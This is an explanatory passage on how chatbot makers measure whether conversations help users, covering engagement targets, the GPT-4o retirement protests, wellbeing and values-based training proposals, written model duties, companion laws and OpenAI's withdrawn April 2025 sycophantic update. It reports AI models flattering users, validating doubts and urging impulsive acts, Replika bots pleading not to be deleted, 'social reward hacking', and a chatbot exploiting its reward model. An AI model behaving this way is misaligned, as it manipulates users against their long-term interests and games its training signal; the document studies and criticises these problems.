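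It also matters which return visits a company tries to increase. Owen, who opens the chatbot once a month after his bad winter, would count as retained by a monthly measure but not by a daily one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

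### What companion makers say

Replika founder Eugenia Kuyda has criticized engagement as a goal for years. In Kahn's *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (2023), she said that Replika earned its money from subscriptions and so did not try to maximize engagement. Instead, the company tried to monitor whether users reported being happier or less lonely after a conversation. In a talk covered by Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, she warned that relationships "that keep us addicted are almost always unhealthy".

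Kuyda's alternative still relies heavily on users' verdicts, because users who say they feel better after a chat are expressing approval. In *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, an interview published in February 2026, Rödder (2026) suggested to Kuyda that charging for intimate conversations might tie users more closely to the app. Kuyda replied, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" Subscriptions give a company less reason to lengthen sessions, but as much reason as ever to prevent cancellations.

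Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025. Her successor, Dmytro Klochko, promises in an undated statement on Replika's website to help users "flourish in real life" and to nudge them to contact people they know. Ratings of conversations can't show whether the company keeps that promise.

Character.AI has changed its position more visibly. In July 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNN (2025) that he wanted people to create stories with the app instead of consuming "brain rot" on social media. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports his figure that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting with its characters, nearly as long as people spend on YouTube. PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With 'AI Friends'* reports that in August he was still describing a future with AI friends, who he said would not be "a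 replacement for your real friends".

In November 2025 Character.AI closed its chats to under-18s, which fits the argument against paternalism, since Mill also limited that argument to adults. By spring 2026 Anand was calling the product "the AI entertainment app", in The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*. The new label makes ratings look like a better measure, because enjoyment is most of what an entertainment app is meant to provide. But someone who confides in a character every night may keep doing so whatever the company calls its app.

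### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the old model from the menu. Users protested at once, many under the hashtag #keep4o. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying users. Turley said in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that the company had wanted to keep things simple and had not realized how many power users it had.

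The dispute resumed in September, when Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be about 100,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). People on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o, so the figure is a poor measure of how many users would have liked to.

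Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that protesters wrote in the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Posts that described the change as forced were more than three times as likely as most other posts to invoke users' rights (52% against 15%), though only 31 posts described it that way.

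Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two headings. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each, so they represent committed campaigners rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

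Only 2% of the posts were mainly about alternatives. Lai suggests this is because many users thought of their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A competitor's chatbot couldn't replace that companion, so these users protested instead of leaving. This weakens the argument that disappointed users leave, because someone who sees a companion this way may put up with a great deal before giving it up.

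### What the attachment shows

On a favourable reading, the protesters knew what they had lost, since they gave specific reasons and many had been paying for the product. People grieve for friends because friends are good for them, so grief over a chatbot does not prove that it did harm.

Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) takes the opposite view of users who called GPT-4o their partner or compared it to a best friend: "These people need help, and that help isn’t going to come from a chatbot." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy, also treats the protest as grief over a broken attachment, not a rational judgment about lost capability. But even if the newer models are just as empathetic, users may have been right that they had lost a voice they valued.

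Users also may not have written all of the protests themselves. In a post that Kellogg reproduces, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that many of the messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o". That would be troubling if the chatbot had encouraged the appeals, but people also use chatbots to write letters they fully mean.

People suffer when they lose a good friend and also when they give up something that was harming them, so we can't tell from grief alone which reading is right. Lai and Wu studied posts and didn't measure how the people who wrote them were doing. To find out more, researchers would have had to follow heavy users for months after the retirement and see whether they found other company or stayed worse off. Each reading may well be true of some users.

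The Reddit users who say that validation helped them are harder to dismiss. Noshin and colleagues found people who credited ChatGPT's affirming replies with helping them recognize abuse, calm their self-criticism or get through autistic meltdowns, and some said it had saved their lives. In a rough keyword count, positive feelings about such behaviour were about as common as negative ones (10% and 9% of the discussion). These are the users' own accounts, and people harmed by validation may not have noticed the harm. But some of this validation isn't sycophancy, because telling someone who was abused that it was not their fault is usually true.

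### When the arguments hold

Altman's August 2025 post goes some way towards saying when heavy use is a good sign. He would be proud of ChatGPT, he wrote, if people who relied on it a lot were making progress towards their own goals and growing more satisfied with life over the years. It would be bad if they felt better after talking but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being", or if they wanted to use it less and felt they couldn't. Together with the arguments themselves, this suggests four conditions for trusting ratings and return visits:

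- Users understand what they are dealing with, including that the company may have trained the chatbot to win their approval.
- They have real alternatives, whether another product or other people, and can leave without losing something they can't replace.
- They can stop when they want to. If the people whom a chatbot fails feel compelled to return, its retention may rise because of them.
- They can perceive the benefits and the harms, and soon enough to act on them. Martin would have to notice that he is losing his friends and connect this with his evenings at the chatbot.

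A person who asks for help with a spreadsheet usually meets all four conditions, because they can see whether the formula works and can try other chatbots. Martin, late at night, may not meet any of them. The arguments are therefore weakest for companions, although some of the angriest objections to a company's interference came from people who had lost a companion.

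## The case for other measures: later wellbeing, meaning and standards of conduct

Critics of ratings and return visits have proposed several measures to replace them in judging conversations like Martin's. A company could ask people weeks later how things turned out. It could find out what people consider meaningful and train its chatbot to support that. Or it could write down how a chatbot should treat people and hold it to those standards, regardless of how users rate it.

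### A mode for later wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues would keep user approval as the goal for coding or summarizing, where users can judge the result at once. They object to that goal when people ask a chatbot about their relationships, habits and hard decisions. For those conversations, they want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that the company trains and tests for users' long-term wellbeing. They compare this mode to mentors and therapists, whom people trust partly because they will say unwelcome things.

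Anderson and colleagues argue that a company that trains on approval has already decided when to measure success, whose interests count and how the chatbot should behave, usually without discussing these choices. Such a company measures success at the end of a reply, whereas they would ask users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Approval also takes only the current user into account. If Martin gets help with a cruel message to a friend, his thumbs-up enters the training data but the friend's hurt does not. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add limits on harm to other people.

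Today's chatbots mostly act as a compliant concierge. Anderson and colleagues would let the user choose between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with the user, and a coach that challenges the user when it matters. They point out that users complained when ChatGPT flattered them and again when it turned cold. They blame both complaints on a chatbot that can only agree or refuse. A coach could disagree, give a short reason tied to the user's own goals, and then let the user overrule it.

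The mode would also track patterns within a conversation or over several weeks, such as repeated requests for reassurance, rising distress, lost sleep or reliance on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. Its first response would be small. Suppose Martin picks the coach and tells it that he wants to keep his old friends. After three weeks of nightly chats, the chatbot might mention that he has described several unreturned calls and ask whether he would like to ring someone first. He could say no and carry on. A month later, he would answer a short survey on whether he was glad of how he had spent his evenings.

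The weakness is that Martin has to switch the mode on. Someone who thinks the evenings are going well has little reason to switch it on, and the people who choose a coach may be those who were already watching their habits.

### Which reply gets the credit?

Later outcomes are also hard to train on. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, but over several weeks the replies keep the user from facing the situation honestly. If the user later wishes they had faced it sooner, it is unclear which replies training should make less likely. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

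Effects on later regret can take much larger experiments to detect than effects on immediate ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, an experimenter needs roughly $16/d^2$ people in each. Suppose a flattering style raises immediate ratings by 0.2 standard deviations but raises regret a month later by only 0.01. The experimenter then needs about 400 people per group to detect the effect on ratings and 160,000 to detect the effect on regret. If only one person in ten answers the follow-up, each group must start with 1.6 million. An effect this small on each person could still matter, because the chatbot has so many users.

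Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, which take different amounts of effort. The easiest is a score for single replies, based on features that psychologists link to wellbeing. A reply might score higher for helping the user live with uncertainty, inviting them to see another person's side, or offering comfort without endorsing their story. A grader can score these features immediately, but researchers first have to show that the features lead to better outcomes.

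A costlier option is a value model, which estimates partway through a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The company can then reward each reply for changing the estimate. Anderson and colleagues mention a method for this called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the original reward for reply $t$, which stays at zero until the follow-up answer arrives. $\Phi(s_t)$ is the estimated outcome given the conversation so far, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. For example, with $\gamma = 1$, the estimate in a three-reply conversation might start at 0.5, drop to 0.4 after the first reply and rise to 0.7 after the second. A month after the third reply, the user reports no regret, which gives a reward of 1. By convention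 $\Phi$ is zero after this report, so the three replies earn −0.1, +0.3 and 1 − 0.7 = +0.3.

The total is 0.5, which is the real outcome minus the starting estimate. The estimates in between cancel out, so inflating them doesn't raise the chatbot's total reward. If the user had reported regret, worth 0, the last reply would have received −0.7 and the total would have been −0.5. But this protection only works if the company collects real outcomes. If it trained on the estimates alone, they would be another reward model that the chatbot could exploit, as happened with version 12 of Meta's character chatbot.

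The signal that needs the most data is a comparison of whole conversation histories. The company would rank a series of conversations that ended in clarity above one that ended in regret, without working out which reply was responsible. It would need follow-up answers from many users.

Critics could reply that follow-ups are patchy, biased and an excuse for surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and want it to be voluntary and minimal. They add that engagement targets also have long-term effects on people's lives, which nobody audits. In their view, product features such as the break reminders OpenAI shows during long sessions can't make up for leaving training unchanged, because a chatbot trained for approval will keep undermining them.

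### The charge of paternalism

One objection to the proposal is that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback, and could overrule the chatbot or switch the mode off. They would also require providers to state publicly what each mode aims to do. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults, labels and menu layouts steer people, and they want outsiders to audit those choices too.

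This answer works well where the chatbot holds Martin to goals he has set himself, but it is less useful for choosing the questions in the follow-up survey. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to one theory of wellbeing, and they suggest both the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler. On the first, Martin decides what a satisfactory life is. The second covers positive emotion, engagement (absorption), relationships, meaning and accomplishment, which is close to an objective list. Martin could score well on one and badly on the other, in which case whoever chose the questionnaire would have decided whether the chatbot counted as helping him.

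### When a chatbot changes what people want

Another problem with a survey after six months is that the chatbot may have changed Martin's standards. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers usually treat people's goals as fixed before the AI system arrives. In a long relationship with a companion, they write, the system can influence both what a person wants and how that person judges what they get. A company that trains on the person's feedback is then trying to satisfy wants and standards that its own product keeps changing. "Socioaffective alignment" is their name for the task of making AI systems serve human goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other.

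Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses social and emotional cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions. It gets longer conversations, more disclosures or better ratings this way, at the expense of the person's long-term psychological wellbeing. Their examples include flattery and Replika chatbots' pleas to users not to delete the app. They stress that this can happen without anyone intending it, and quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without looking for anything like that and who wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked."

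Competence, autonomy and belonging, which psychologists consider basic needs, give rise to conflicts within the same person. People need competence, but a chatbot that always supplies the answer may weaken their skills, so a better one might sometimes make them work out the answer themselves. Autonomy means making choices that are really their own, yet people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to. A companion can meet some of the need to belong by easing loneliness, but a relationship without friction may leave a person less able to compromise with people who have needs of their own.

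Kirk and colleagues offer a framework but no experiment, and they note that most research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions. But the problem they describe affects later surveys as well as ratings. After six months Martin may truthfully report that he has enough company, because he has come to expect less of it. The firm could reduce this risk by asking him at the start what he would count as a good year, or by asking how often he sees his friends. People also change their standards for good reasons, as when someone learns to enjoy being alone, and Kirk and colleagues admit that legitimate change is hard to tell from undue influence. They propose systems that point out patterns users would not endorse if they noticed them.

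### What people find meaningful

Joe Edelman has long argued that products should serve what people find meaningful, not just what they choose. He worked on an early measure of this kind at Couchsurfing, a website that matches travellers with people who have a spare couch. Tristan Harris, a former Google designer, described the measure in a 2014 talk. Couchsurfing estimated how many hours hosts and guests had spent together and how good that time had been, and subtracted the hours they had spent on the website. A pair with 20 good hours together and 3 hours on the website would score 17. By this measure, Owen's chatbot would gain credit for the evening he later spent with his brother and lose some for the hours of practice.

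Edelman later co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) sets out the institute's method and was supported by an OpenAI programme on democratic input. It starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a dear friend will check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy reflects a value, because the person cares about it for its own sake. A preference for one restaurant depends on which restaurants the person knows, and a slogan like "family first" is too vague to guide a choice.

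To make values specific, Klingefjord and colleagues ask what a person pays attention to when choosing. They keep only the things that the person believes are worth attending to as part of living well. They define a value as a set of these things that people often use together in a particular kind of choice. Martin might say that on a good evening with a friend, he notices moments when one of them admits something difficult and chances to help. He may have neither with the chatbot, although he likes its replies.

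### One card

The method starts with an interview by a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the institute's 2023 trial. Participants picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT and said what it should consider in its answer. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do homework, and someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. When a participant answered with a rule or a slogan, the interviewer asked for a time when they had lived by it, or for someone they admired who did.

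One participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion would be murder. When the interviewer asked for a personal story, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She wrote that she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered being scared and not thinking through the outcome. Now she considers how others would feel, and reading the Bible makes her more confident in her decisions.

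From this GPT-4 wrote a values card, which is a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to:

| Religious Adherence | |
|---|---|
| Summary | ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs |
| Situations | where those beliefs guide the user's decisions |
| Feelings | of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles |
| Actions | that fit the user's beliefs |
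| Consequences | of not following them |

The participant accepted the card for Christians but would not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist in what she considered a false religion. The interviewer assured her that the card was about her own values and would not guide every conversation. She refused again before finally agreeing, "but only with fellow Christians". The interviewer thanked her and submitted the card.

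The card leaves out her condition, her fear and her concern for other people's feelings, which were the most personal things she had mentioned. The assurance is also hard to reconcile with the project's purpose of building a shared guide for chatbots. The card records GPT-4's interpretation of her answers, which she was willing to accept after some persuasion.

### From cards to a moral graph

GPT-4 next merges cards that express the same value and writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and judge whether the person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, for instance because it shows what mattered about the other. In the homework case, participants judged the move from "Inspiring Discipline"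 to "Igniting Curiosity" to be a gain, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the better way to reach it. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family life, because those are different goods.

When most participants agree about a move, it becomes an arrow in a network called a moral graph. The researchers rank the values with PageRank, the method that Google first used to rank web pages:

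$$R(v) = b + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{R(u)}{k(u)}$$

Every value $v$ gets the same small base score $b$, plus a share of the score of each value $u$ with an arrow pointing to $v$. That share is usually 0.85 divided by $k(u)$, the number of arrows that leave $u$. Suppose a lonely user asks a chatbot for company, and people have proposed four values: steady comfort, distraction, patient listening, and a way back to friends. Participants think it wiser to move from comfort to listening, from distraction to listening, and from listening to a way back to friends. A simple count would put listening first, because it has two arrows pointing to it and the way back to friends has one. With PageRank, comfort and distraction score $b$ each, listening scores $2.7b$, and the way back to friends scores about $3.3b$. The way back to friends ranks first because it improves on listening, which improves on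 two other values.

A chatbot trained on the graph would identify the context at each point in a conversation and look up the highest-ranked value for it. A person or another model would then judge how well the chatbot's reply attended to the things listed on that value's card. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a chatbot this way when they published the method.

Participants judged the card "Faith-anchored personal growth" wiser than "Religious Adherence". Under the first card, ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and their own conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a move away from ideology. A believer who thinks scripture settles the matter could object that "wiser" here means more liberal, and that GPT-4's stories were designed to make each move look like progress. The researchers acknowledge that a persuasive story might sway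 participants.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. People's judgments were fairly consistent, since the graph contained only one small loop, in which each value counts as wiser than the one before and the first as wiser than the last.

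Participants liked the process. About 89% felt well represented, 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position, 75% gained respect for the other participants and 70% learned something about other people's values. On every question the researchers compared, the process scored higher than a rival method in which people vote on one another's suggested rules.

But these figures are also approval ratings, and participants gave them soon after a polite chatbot had taken an interest in their lives and called their input invaluable. People can report whether they accept a process, so the ratings are reasonable evidence of legitimacy, which is what the researchers wanted to show, but not that the winning values are wiser or that anyone's life would have more meaning if a chatbot followed them. Klingefjord and colleagues also overstate one result. An appendix presents what appears to be the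 same 89% as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own, but people can consider the outcome fair without agreeing with the value that won.

Another result depends less on whether participants were pleased. When participants chose cards describing the values a chatbot should apply to their question, they picked cards that others had written for a different question about as often as cards written for theirs (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers conclude that the cards apply to new situations, but the cards could also be so general that they suit almost any question.

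The other result is about expertise. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of them (22%). It rose in the PageRank order as more judgments came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The rise is consistent with the method finding people who know a subject first-hand, but it involves only one value in one scenario, and none of the three scenarios was about companionship.

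Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord widened their aim in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), where they and many co-authors argue that aligning an AI system with its operator is not enough if the operator's own goals conflict with what people value. The argument fits companion apps well, since a chatbot trained on values cards would still belong to a company with retention targets. They propose a research programme to build richer descriptions of values into institutions and markets as well as AI systems, but have not yet shown that this makes chatbot users better off.

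### Written duties

Doctors and lawyers have duties to their clients that don't depend on how satisfied the clients are. Some people think chatbots should have similar duties to their users. Unlike a score, a duty rules some replies out. In the earlier example of a flawed business plan, the flattering reply beat the honest one once predicted thumbs-ups had enough weight. If the chatbot has a duty not to praise a plan with a serious flaw, the flattering reply is ruled out no matter how much weight thumbs-ups have.

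Anthropic and OpenAI have published long statements of how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, which the company replaced with a new version in January 2026. Anthropic says it now prefers to give Claude reasons rather than rules, because a model that understands the reasons should cope better with new situations. It keeps fixed rules for a few very dangerous matters. It wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

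In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, for example when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

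OpenAI relies more on ranked instructions, and its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out several levels of authority. Users can change most defaults about style, but neither they nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override a rule at the top level, called "root". In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion, according to the *Model Release Notes*. A company that built AI companions on OpenAI's models therefore could not legitimately instruct them to cut customers off from their friends.

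Another section of the Model Spec, "No other objectives", dates from September 2025. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". An update in August 2026 clarified how the models should handle relationships with teenagers. On the same day, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with features to promote healthy use (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

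The two companies give different reasons for being cautious about users' lives. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the person's long-term interests and use judgment. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Their documents would still often lead to the same reply. If Martin asked a chatbot to confirm that his old friends don't deserve him, both would steer it away from simply agreeing.

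His ordinary nightly chat is a harder case. To apply its own rule, a company still needs some measure of wellbeing to judge whether the chat is "non-beneficial" or against his "genuine interest". Other duties are easier to check from a transcript. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who was leading OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that ChatGPT should be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds" and should not, for example, have an invented backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death.

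Written duties also don't replace scores. Anthropic has Claude rank possible replies by the constitution and uses the rankings in training. OpenAI has published a set of tests for its Model Spec and added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. Such scores largely avoid the credit-assignment problem, because a grader can judge conduct as soon as it happens. But a chatbot might still score well for telling Martin every night that friends are important, even if it then keeps him talking for another hour.

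Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI notes that its document covers the model and not the whole product, so it leaves out notifications, prices and growth targets. OpenAI introduced the rule on real-world ties in the same month as the memo Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported on raising daily use.

### What the companion laws require

Some much narrower duties are now law. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. They must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. The state's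 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and to have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

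An early version of the California bill would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. Neither law restricts training on engagement or requires companies to find out how their users fare. Martin is an adult who chats for an hour a night, so he would never see a three-hour reminder, and the notice he would see in New York would tell him something he already knows.

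### Where the views part

Suppose Martin answers a survey after six months and is content. He regrets nothing and has not called his friends. A company that trusts users' choices would leave him alone, and so would one that measured only regret and life satisfaction. A company that also asked about relationships would have to decide whether his contentment outweighs the loss. An interviewer from the Meaning Alignment Institute would ask what he used to value in those friendships and whether he still finds it anywhere. A chatbot with a duty to respect real-world ties should never have encouraged him to withdraw, whatever he says in the survey.

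These responses differ partly over which of Martin's judgments should count most. Defenders of users' choices go by what he does tonight. Anderson and colleagues give more weight to what he thinks later, but a person may regret in March something that was worth doing in January. Klingefjord and colleagues go by what he values when he thinks carefully about a real choice, and then let other people judge whether another value is wiser. Defenders of users' choices are likely to find letting other people judge the hardest step to accept.

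People also disagree about where his wants came from. Those who would trust him assume that he had these wants before he used the chatbot. If Kirk and colleagues are right, the conversations created some of them, so deferring to them partly means deferring to the company. A defender can answer that friends, books and advertisements also shape people's wants, and nobody concludes that adults should stop choosing for themselves. The strength of that answer depends largely on whether the chatbot influences people in the same way, given that the company can train it on the reactions of millions of people.

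His two friends also have an interest, since he no longer calls them. Anderson and colleagues would count harm to others, but a neglected friendship is probably not the kind of harm that would justify interference. Mill thought people should be free to keep or avoid company as they please.

Finally, the two sides fear different mistakes. If a company defers to users, it will sometimes do nothing while a person loses touch with everyone he knows. But intervening will sometimes mean lecturing someone like Owen, who is practising a call to his brother and doesn't need to be told that family is important. The lecture may make him quit before he makes the call.

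## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In testing, users had preferred this version and returned to it more often. OpenAI published two posts explaining what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported on events inside the company, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

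### A version called HH

OpenAI's engineers usually test small changes to training one at a time and then combine the promising ones. For the April update they made many candidate versions, kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

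By then, OpenAI considered return visits important. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had begun tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. He recalled colleagues asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not".

HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff chat with a new model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

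OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of the two posts, gives a milder account. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some worried more about tone and style. This account implies a gap in OpenAI's testing, while the employees' account implies that the company overrode a fairly specific warning. In both accounts, OpenAI chose its users' approval over its testers' impressions.

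### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later described behaviour more serious than flattery, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

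OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reports that Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paying users later that day.

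HH also broke an existing rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, which required ChatGPT to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". OpenAI's launch process had no test for whether new versions followed this rule.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the second post, from May 2, the likely cause was the update's combination of changes, including new uses of user feedback, fresher data and adjustments to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

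OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part".

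Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Some invented numbers show how changes that seem harmless alone could together favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, the thumbs reward adds 0.15 to the flattering reply, and another change adds 0.10. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, by 0.05 or 0.10, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05.

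Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams examined what went into HH and found that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That may well be right, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports the obvious test, which would be to retrain HH without the thumbs reward and keep everything else the same.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on another kind of approval. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference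 optimization".

Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained heavily on such choices did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes one person who worked on the model as saying that the effect on daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates. Removing the thumbs reward would therefore not have stopped GPT-4o from learning what users liked.

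### Which checks passed

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between replies, patterns of use | Users preferred it and returned more often |
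| Hands-on testing | How the model behaves in conversation | "Slightly off", according to some testers |
| Sycophancy | Unwarranted agreement and praise | No test in the launch process |
| Mirroring and emotional reliance | Copying the user, and users' dependence on the chatbot | Research only, not yet part of the launch process |

The missing sycophancy test was technically feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own test, and after the rollback it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

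OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its other tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

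In the first post, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would be an improvement if people tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

### The version that came back

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". It still flattered users, though less blatantly than the update they had protested against. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

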